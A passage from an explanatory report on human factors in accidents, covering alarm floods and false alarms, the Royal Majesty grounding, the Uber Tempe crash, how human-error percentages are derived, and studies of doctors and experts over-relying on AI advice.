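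In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act on it.

HSE found that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. But the flood of alarms in the last 11 minutes can't explain why nobody had found the closed valve in the previous hours. HSE's other criticisms do more to explain this. The screens gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily compare the flow of liquid into the vessel with the flow out. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, much as pilots continue an approach they should abandon.

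### How many alarms can one operator handle?

An alarm flood occurs when more alarms arrive in a short time than an operator can read and act on. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published benchmarks for a single operator in its guide *Alarm Systems*, usually known as EEMUA 191.

| Situation | Number of alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
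| Normal operation | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Normal operation | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| Normal operation | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive; operators will probably stop using the alarms |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
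| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

At Milford Haven, there were about 125 alarms per operator in ten minutes. Under ISA-18.2, a later American standard, an alarm flood begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

These thresholds rest mainly on industrial experience and judgment, so they don't mark a point at which accidents become more likely. Averages can also hide bursts of alarms. A plant averaging one alarm every ten minutes would have 72 in a 12-hour shift and meet the benchmark for normal operation, but if 60 of those arrived in the same ten minutes, the operator would still be overwhelmed.

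Many alarms require no action, and engineers call these nuisance alarms. Some switch on and off repeatedly because a reading is hovering around its limit. Others stay lit for days, like many of those at Three Mile Island, or duplicate another alarm. One fault can also set off dozens of alarms as its effects spread, so alarm floods tend to come when operators are busiest.

Giving alarms different priorities helps operators decide which to deal with first, but only if few have the top priority. A common guideline is to make about 5 percent of alarms high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. In a flood of 100 alarms with those proportions, an operator could start with five, but if designers had marked 80 as high priority, the operator would still have 80 to sort through.

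Alarm floods still happen. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2024 that control-room operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about 50 every ten minutes, shared between the operators. The board concluded that the flood had distracted them and contributed to delays and errors.

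Automating some of the operators' other work may not give them more time for alarms. The US nuclear regulator tested two forms of automation in a simulated control room. In one, the computer acted only if the operator agreed, and in the other it went ahead unless the operator objected. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, report that the second, more automated form did not consistently reduce workload. Operators responded faster in some situations but felt more time pressure in others, especially during simpler tasks. One possible reason is that an operator who can only object has to keep up with the computer's pace.

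### Why do people ignore alarms that are often false?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less often, or more slowly, to an alarm that has often been false. As the earlier example of a flight warning system showed, even an accurate alarm is mostly false when the event it detects is rare. The share of alarms that are true is:

(*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the chance that the event is present at a given check, *h* is the share of events the system catches, and *f* is the share of harmless checks that set off an alarm. With the figures from that example (1 in 10,000, 99 percent and 1 percent), about 1 percent of alarms are true. If the system checks once a minute, the operator will hear about 14 false alarms a day and one true alarm a week.

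The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| How common the event is | Events caught | False alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 checks | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 checks | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 checks | 80% | 0.1% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 checks | 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 checks | 99% | 1% | 50% |

In the third row, a less sensitive system gives a tenth as many false alarms but misses one event in five, and 93 percent of its alarms are still false.

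Responding to an alarm that is true 1 percent of the time is worthwhile if the danger is great enough. But people don't seem to decide this way. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, students heard alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they responded to about half the alarms when half were true.

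This strategy is called probability matching, and it is usually a poor one. Suppose 75 percent of alarms are true, the person can't tell which, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. Someone who responds to every alarm will be right 75 percent of the time, compared with only 62.5 percent for someone who responds to a random 75 percent of them (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

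#### Are false alarms worse than misses?

People can lose confidence in an alarm system if it sounds when nothing is wrong or stays silent when something is. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is attending to other work while it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed events to reduce reliance.

In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared the effects of missed failures and false alarms. They had 32 students steer a marker on a screen while an automatic aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid that often missed failures seemed to affect only reliance (assuming all is well when the aid is silent). An aid that often gave false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance (responding to its alarms), and it harmed overall performance more. False alarms are easy to notice,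 which may explain why they damaged trust in the whole system.

This doesn't mean that designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. The students had nothing to lose from a missed failure, but one missed gas leak could do more harm than months of annoying false alarms. In the 2019 experiment with three automated displays, people also overlooked the automation's misses far more often than its false alarms. Misses may therefore damage people's trust in the alarm less than false alarms do, but be harder for them to correct.

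#### Do professionals ignore real alarms?

Evidence from working air traffic controllers is more reassuring. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues published a study of 495 alerts from the system that warns US controllers when two aircraft may come too close. They used recorded flight paths to work out which alerts were true and how the controllers responded. About 45 percent of the alerts were false.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often begun to move the aircraft apart before the alert sounded.

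The controllers could see the aircraft on radar, so they could check whether an alert was true. More than half the alerts were true, far more than in the 1 percent example. The study therefore shows that false alarms don't always make professionals ignore real ones, but it can't show how people would respond if nearly every alarm were false and they had no quick way to check. The operators at Three Mile Island were closer to that situation, because they had learned to treat the hot pipe, a genuine sign of an open valve, as normal.

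### The *Royal Majesty*

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the ship's navigation error to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. This estimate did not allow for the wind and current pushing the ship west. The drift averaged only about half a nautical mile an hour, but it continued for more than 33 hours.

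The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. It then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a display about three inches high. The officers understood these abbreviations and read positions from the same display every hour, but none noticed the letters until after the grounding. The receiver could also have set off a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

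#### An alarm that could not sound

The autopilot had its own loud alarm. It made a separate estimate of the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. When the GPS receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both devices used the same speed and heading data. Their positions were wrong but agreed almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound.

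The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to recognize the marker. The autopilot's manufacturer expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank data or stop transmitting. Each device worked as its designers intended, and the fault was in how the two worked together.

The officers had learned to trust the loud alarm because, in earlier episodes of poor GPS reception, it usually sounded and the map on the radar screen jumped about. The NTSB thought they had come to treat the alarm's silence as proof that the GPS was working. This reliance on the alarm led to an omission error. Wiener and Curry had warned about such reliance in 1980, calling it primary-backup inversion, in which people stop checking the main source of information and depend on the warning meant to back it up.

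#### The checks nobody used

The officers had several ways to discover the error:

- **Loran-C.** This radio navigation system was independent of GPS and showed the correct position after the grounding.
- **The depth alarm.** Officers normally set it to sound with three metres of water under the ship, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbours. At three metres it might have given 40 minutes' warning.
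- **The radar.** The second officer had reduced its range from 12 miles to six. At 12 miles, Nantucket would have appeared on the screen.
- **The lookouts.** They reported lights that should not have been visible from the planned route, and later blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows.

The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, the gap should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C was faulty and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The captain had told them to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the plotted positions had the same error.

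The chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the start of the shipping lane, and one appeared on radar at about the right time and place. It was probably a different buoy, but the sun's glare kept him from seeing it and he did not confirm which it was. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He discounted the missing buoy as evidence against the GPS because, he explained later, the GPS itself showed the ship on course and the radar might have failed to pick up the buoy.

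The label "over-reliance" is easier to justify here than for most of the aircraft crews, because the officers had more than a day to check, rather than a few seconds. But the cruise line had not prepared them well. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), it bought none of the classroom and simulator training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals and working beside colleagues, mostly in routine conditions, so he had probably seen few malfunctions.

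### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber paid an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

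| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Its classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | It recognizes an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system plans to slow down gradually |
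| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it was worried that the system would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. During that second, the system suppressed hard braking while it checked the danger or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator. If full braking under the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the system was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Uber had reduced the risk of false alarms by relying on the operator to catch real emergencies without help.

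An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late to prevent the crash. Earlier in the trip, the operator took control about three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. Watching the road would have helped more than an alert, since the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond.

#### The operator

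The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had rarely needed to intervene over her long experience with the system, which may well have made looking away seem safe. But she put the phone in place before leaving the garage, so her case differs from that of the students in the 1993 engine-gauge experiment, who neglected one assigned task for others. People also use phones while driving ordinary cars, so we can't tell from this one crash how much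 of her behaviour was due to the automation.

#### The employer's choices

Uber's cars originally carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

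A second operator might have noticed Herzberg, or discouraged the first from watching television. The benefit isn't certain, because pairs in Skitka's flight experiment followed as much wrong advice as people flying alone. The co-pilots in that experiment had other work to do, as did Uber's second operators.

Uber also removed a more reliable protection by switching off the Volvo's own automatic braking in self-driving mode, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

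Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their few reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Even so, the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention while the car was moving and left Volvo's braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards. But its cars were limited to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so the result doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

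## How often do these factors cause accidents, and how would we know?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often cognitive load, decision biases or over-reliance on automation cause accidents. The percentages people quote are usually for "human error", which also includes slips of the hand, deliberate rule-breaking and lack of knowledge. They also depend heavily on what the analyst decides to count.

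### Where the percentages come from

The usual claim is that 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents involve human error. *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, a US report on how to classify accidents, gives that range for civil and military flying and cites three studies from the 1990s. It describes human error as "implicated" in these accidents, which is weaker than saying that error caused them.

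The share of accidents involving human error can also rise while flying gets safer. According to the same report, accidents due only to mechanical failure fell markedly over 40 years, while those involving human error fell much more slowly. Suppose an air force has 50 accidents of each kind in a decade. Better engines then cut the mechanical ones to 10, and better training cuts the others to 40. The share involving human error rises from 50 to 80 percent, although there are fewer such accidents.

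For workplaces, the best-known figure is older and worse documented. The safety writer Herbert Heinrich, working from an insurance company's records, attributed 88 percent of accidents to people's unsafe acts and 10 percent to unsafe machines, and called 2 percent unavoidable. These add up to 100, so each accident apparently got only one cause. If a worker reached carelessly into a machine with no guard, someone had to choose whether to attribute the accident to the worker or the machine. Nobody can check those choices now because, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the original files no longer exist. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, treats the emphasis on unsafe acts as a myth that the safety profession has found hard to give up.

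In a US government survey of road crashes, the driver was assigned the "critical reason" for the crash in 94 percent of cases. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) quotes the road safety agency's own warning that this reason is "often the last failure in the causal chain" and should not be read as the cause. Drivers are usually the last people who could have prevented a crash, so a method that looks for the last failure will usually identify the driver.

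Dybvik and colleagues note that estimates for shipping run from 65 to 96 percent, depending on accident type and research method. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) shows how one set of investigations can produce several answers. Its database separates accident events, such as a wrong turn, from the factors that contributed to them, such as fatigue or bad lighting.

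| What the agency counted, 2015–2024 | Human share |
|---|---|
| Accident events classed as human action | 57.7% |
| Contributing factors classed as human behaviour | 50.5% |
| Contributing factors classed as human behaviour or linked to a human action | 78.8% |

The last figure is higher because it includes equipment, procedures and surroundings whenever they contributed to someone's action. If a badly designed display misleads an officer, the display counts as part of the "human element". The agency's summary presents 78.8 percent as a share of accidents, but in the detailed section it is a share of factors.

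### Do analysts agree?

In *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, Johnson and Holloway classified the causes and contributing factors in 22 official reports of major US marine accidents from 1996 to 2006. They attributed 27 percent to individual error and 53 percent to failures of organizations, including regulators. A study of US marine accident reports from 1975 to 2017, described by the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU), put human error at 75 percent after including mistakes by people outside the crew. Much of the gap probably comes from how each study defined human error, since a manager's bad decision counts as human error in one and organizational failure in the other.

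The share of factors attributed to human error also depends on the type of flying. In Johnson and Holloway's earlier work on aviation, human error made up 37 percent of the factors in US reports and 50 percent in Canadian ones. The Canadian reports included more small private aircraft, where a single pilot does most of the work and there may be no company to criticize.

Even two people using the same method on the same reports can disagree. Johnson and Holloway, in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, read 27 reports separately. One classed 56 percent of the probable causes as human error and the other 75 percent. The first put air traffic control and loading mistakes in separate categories, but including them raises the lower figure only to about 64 percent. They agreed better about management, which accounted for about 1 percent of probable causes and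 27 percent of contributing factors, so counting only probable causes would make management seem almost irrelevant.

### What a list of automation accidents can show

Counts of automation accidents have a different problem. Gawron lists 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013 as examples of trouble with cockpit automation. A researcher who later sorted them found that 58 percent involved poor situation awareness in crews who were out of the loop, 27 percent involved confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36 percent involved difficulty directing it. Some cases fell into more than one of these categories.

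These percentages describe a collection of examples, which may not be typical of accidents in general. Much of the list comes from a 1996 report by the US aviation regulator. Only two of the 26 cases happened after that year, and Air France 447 is missing, so the list can't show whether automation accidents are becoming more or less common. Automation's role also varied greatly between cases. In São Paulo in 1996, a thrust reverser opened during take-off, and the automation's contribution was a misleading alert.

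Reports that pilots file themselves also miss errors the pilots never noticed, such as a minute spent in the wrong mode. The regulator's team found a lack of mode awareness in only 6 percent of the reports it analysed. Gawron relays the team's explanation that people find it hard to report something they were not aware of.

### The flights nobody counts

To find out whether a habit is dangerous, researchers need to know how often people have it without coming to harm. Suppose investigators find that crews skipped a certain check in 9 of 12 accidents. They would also need to know how often crews skip it on flights that end safely.

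| | Flights | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If most crews skip the check** | | | |
| Check skipped | 3 million | 9 | 3 |
| Check made | 1 million | 3 | 3 |
| **If few crews skip the check** | | | |
| Check skipped | 1 million | 9 | 9 |
| Check made | 3 million | 3 | 1 |

The accident records are identical in both cases, but skipping the check makes no difference to the risk in the first case and is associated with nine times the risk in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires data on uneventful flights. Few studies have counted these, though Rhoda and Pawlak did so for flights near thunderstorms.

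Accident files also leave out the accidents that automation helps prevent. If a crew climbs away after a terrain warning and lands normally, no accident is recorded. Shipping authorities do ask for reports of dangerous incidents that caused no damage. The European Maritime Safety Agency expects these to outnumber actual casualties, but they made up only 15.5 percent of the 26,751 events that authorities reported over ten years. Investigators opened 1,123 investigations in the same period, about one for every 24 reported events, so the findings on causes come from a small and probably more serious selection.

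Crash data on partly automated cars show how reporting can distort a comparison. Tesla accounted for 273, or about 70 percent, of the crashes involving driver assistance systems that the US road safety agency listed in 2022, according to Streetsblog USA's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022). Without knowing how far each company's cars had driven with the system on, we can't tell from that figure whose system was more dangerous. A company whose cars automatically report crashes will also appear to have more of them. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. After investigating that crash and another, the NTSB concluded that the federal data are probably incomplete. Espeland (2026)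 analysed newer reports for the agency in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* and stated that the presentation made no claims about safety.

### Are more automated airliners safer?

There is a good count of airliner flights. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations by cockpit technology and gives a ten-year average for each.

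| Generation | First flown in service | Cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials, early automatic flight systems | 2.45 | 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and autothrottle | 1.11 | 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computer | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that carry the pilot's commands and limit dangerous manoeuvres | 0.04 | 2025 |

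The pattern suggests that automation has not made airline flying more dangerous overall. But the first two rows describe earlier decades, and Airbus also credits better regulation, training and safety culture for the improvement. Generations 3 and 4 are easier to compare because they flew during the same ten years. Generation 4's fatal accident rate was roughly a third of generation 3's.

Some of that difference has little to do with cockpits. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 jets. One was the Washington collision, which had mainly organizational causes, and the other two were cargo flights. Accident rates also vary by airline. In 2025, airlines on the industry's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights and the rest had 2.55, according to InTravel Report (2026). If audited airlines also tend to fly newer aircraft, some of the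 apparent benefit of newer aircraft is due to the airlines that fly them.

Airbus' classification also favours its newest category. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3 because it lacks the full set of generation 4 protections, so the two MCAS crashes count as generation 3 accidents. Airbus has an interest in generation 4's record, since its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4 flights in 2025. It also left out the 2025 Boeing 787 crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including that crash would raise the ten-year average only slightly.

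Accident totals also depend on the definition used. Airbus counted three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights in 2025. The International Air Transport Association, which uses a wider definition, counted eight in 38.7 million, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

Rates for the kinds of accident each technology was meant to prevent are better evidence that it helped. Generation 3 aircraft introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings, and their rate of flying into the ground was 87 percent lower than generation 2's. Generation 4 aircraft introduced protection against loss of control, and their rate of those accidents was 91 percent lower than generation 3's. These reductions probably overstate the technology's effect, because Airbus averaged the rates over each generation's whole life, and the older aircraft did more of their flying when all flying was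 riskier.

### Judging decisions after the crash

An investigator knows how the flight ended, which makes it harder to judge what the crew should have known. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces and asked them to judge from it how likely each possible outcome had been. On average, people who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57 percent.

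Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues had 112 anaesthetists review cases in which a patient had come to harm. They made two versions of each case, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings of "appropriate" care was 31 percentage points lower for the permanent version. The pilots in Walmsley's study showed the same bias when they judged other pilots' decisions to fly.

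Both biases can inflate counts of human error. Anyone who reads about the *Royal Majesty* knows that two letters on a three-inch display were the most important thing on the bridge, but the officers didn't know that at the time. Analysts could reduce the problem by mixing the accident record with records of voyages that ended safely, reading each one only up to the moment of decision, and marking the mistakes before learning which voyage ended in the accident, but investigators rarely have records of the safe voyages.

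### Individual errors and the systems behind them

The psychologist James Reason distinguished two ways of explaining accidents. One, the person approach, is to look for forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness in whoever made the mistake. The other, the system approach, is to examine working conditions and the defences that should have caught the mistake or limited its effects. Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure*, traces the system approach to Fitts and Jones, who in 1947 tried to understand why pilots' errors had made sense to the pilots at the time. Dekker concludes that human error is a symptom of failure and the place to start an investigation.

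In another system account, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes organizations towards the edge of safe operation, often without anyone deciding to take more risk. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed in 2004 that analysts treat safety as a matter of control and ask which person or device was supposed to keep a danger within limits, and whether that person or device had the information to do it.

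The Uber crash in Tempe looks different under each of these four approaches. The person approach points to the operator's television show, and Reason's system approach points to the missing defences, such as a second operator and the Volvo's own automatic braking. Rasmussen's account fits Uber's cut to one operator per car, and Leveson's fits the supervisors who seldom reviewed the camera recordings. All four descriptions can be true, so a database might file the crash under human error or under management, depending on which description its staff prefer.

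System accounts have a weakness too, because they give analysts no obvious place to stop looking for causes. Johnson and Holloway point out that an analyst can blame a company for the pressure on its staff, and then a regulator for the company's conduct, although laws and politics limit what the regulator can do. Senior managers may also not know how people really work, because their juniors find it hard to pass on bad news. Hindsight affects judgements of managers as much as those of pilots, since an investigator who knows what went wrong can usually find a memo that looks like a warning.

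### Measuring workers before they are injured

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by questioning people first and recording their accidents afterwards. In 2003 Gerard Swaen and colleagues published a study of about 7,000 Dutch workers who answered questions about tiredness and then reported injuries over the following year. Those who needed the most time to recover after work were roughly twice as likely to be injured as those who needed the least. Because the workers answered before these injuries happened, the injuries could not have influenced their answers. But needing recovery is only an indirect sign of cognitive load, since heavy lifting, illness and bad sleep also cause it.

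Lapses of attention last seconds, so a yearly questionnaire will miss them. In a 2004 study, Gary Sorock and colleagues instead interviewed more than 1,000 people with hand injuries and compared conditions just before each injury with the same person's usual working conditions. The risk was about 11 times as high when a tool, machine or material was not behaving as expected. Distraction and rushing also raised the risk, but by less. Comparing people with themselves controls for differences in skill or temperament, but these workers were explaining an injury they had already had, so hindsight could still bias their answers.

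A relative risk does not say what share of injuries a factor accounts for, because that also depends on how common the factor is. If it really is a cause, the share is:

*p* × (*R* − 1) / (1 + *p* × (*R* − 1))

Here *p* is the share of workers exposed and *R* is how many times as likely they are to be injured as unexposed workers. If a third of workers are exposed and their risk is doubled, the factor accounts for 25 percent of injuries. If only 2 percent are exposed and their risk is doubled, it accounts for about 2 percent.

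### From laboratory failures to real ones

Experiments avoid most of these problems, but the machines in them fail far more often than real ones. The more reliable monitor in the 1993 engine-gauge experiment missed 12.5 percent of faults, and the aid in Skitka's flight experiment failed on 12 of 100 events. Researchers choose such rates because they need failures to study. If a real system failed once in 100,000 uses and each session included 100 uses, researchers would need about 1,000 sessions to see one failure.

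The experiments measure how often people miss a failure once it has happened. To get from there to missed failures in service, one has to multiply:

missed failures per use = chance of a failure × share of failures that people miss

The students in Skitka's study missed 41 percent of the events their aid failed to announce. Operators of a system that hardly ever fails may well miss a larger share, since Molloy and Parasuraman's participants often missed a failure that happened only once. But the share can't exceed 100 percent, about 2.4 times the students' figure. If operators miss 41 percent of failures now, making the system ten times more reliable will reduce the number they miss, even if they stop checking it altogether. The more reliable system could still cause more harm if each missed failure were much more serious, for example because operators had lost the skill to recover or the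 company had removed the other safeguards.

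## Do people over-rely on AI advice in the same way?

People follow wrong advice from AI systems much as they followed wrong advice from older decision aids, sometimes after reaching the right answer by themselves. How often they do so is less clear. Reported rates range from about 4 to 48 percent, mainly because researchers count different things and set tasks of very different difficulty. People also reject a lot of correct advice, and they can miss more right answers this way than through over-reliance.

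### From mammogram aids to AI

In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied a computer aid that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers without the aid caught 46 percent of the cancers it failed to mark, while readers with it caught only 21 percent. The misses by readers with the aid were omission errors, since they apparently took the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested commission errors by giving 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell further among the least experienced, from 80 to 20 percent.

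Comparing right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged with no suggestion. Several newer experiments deal with this by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice.

### Doctors who answered first

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors who treat skin conditions. Each doctor first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the doctor saw what an AI system called CORA had chosen, along with passages it cited from medical texts, and could then change the answer.

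The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with AI advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

CORA was wrong about one time in eight. In 48 cases, CORA was wrong but the doctor's first answer was right, and in 17 of those the doctor abandoned that answer. Over-reliance explains these 17 errors better than the difficulty of the cases does, although some of the doctors' first answers were probably lucky guesses.

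The table shows the same 17 errors as a share of four different totals, worked out from the study's figures.

| Decisions counted | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 17 of 736 | 2% |
| Doctor was right at first | 17 of 521 | 3% |
| AI was wrong | 17 of 92 | 18% |
| AI was wrong and doctor was right at first | 17 of 48 | 35% |

A hospital that wants to know how often this system will mislead its doctors needs the first rate. But that rate would fall if the AI made fewer mistakes, even if the doctors became less careful. The last rate is the best guide to how well doctors resist bad advice, but it comes from only 48 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 22 to 49 percent.

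Doctors abandoned their own correct answer more often when they thought evidence supported the AI's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer, compared with 2 of 25 where they saw no support. They made these judgements after seeing the AI's answer, so doctors already inclined to believe it may have read the passages more generously.

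Chanda and colleagues say the overall pattern was not automation bias, because the doctors accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice. That is a strict use of the term, because a doctor can check one of the machine's answers carefully and accept the next without checking it.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion may also reduce over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. In a clinic where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, doctors might therefore defer more often than in this experiment.

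### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, while seeing an AI system's estimates. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

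An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of 560 decisions, or about 7 percent, an expert whose own estimate had been correct followed the AI to an incorrect one. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as the rate of automation bias, and note that an earlier review found rates of 6 to 11 percent in other medical fields.

This 7 percent is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among decisions where the expert could have made this error. But the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. People who estimate by eye often give a slightly different figure the second time, so an expert who moved from 26 to 24 percent for that reason could be counted as having followed the AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many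 experts cross the cutoff anyway.

These errors were equally frequent with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition. They were larger under time pressure, differing from the true percentage by an average of 28 points instead of 19. But with so few errors and such wide variation among them, this gap could easily arise by chance.

There is better evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight. On average, they moved 54 percent of the way from their earlier estimate towards the AI's when they had ten seconds, and 48 percent when they had no time limit. More experienced experts moved less.

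Moving about halfway can be reasonable. If two estimates are about equally good and their errors are unrelated, their average is usually better than either. The experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points under time pressure.

The AI brought experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but it also moved some of them across the 25 percent line, which changed the experts' decisions. For example, an expert who first said 20 percent might see an AI estimate of 40 and settle on 30. Of the 67 decisions in which experts followed the AI across the line, 38 changed for the worse and 29 for the better.

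### Does it matter whether the adviser is a machine?

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

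In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, and the AI was right in about half of them. In trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

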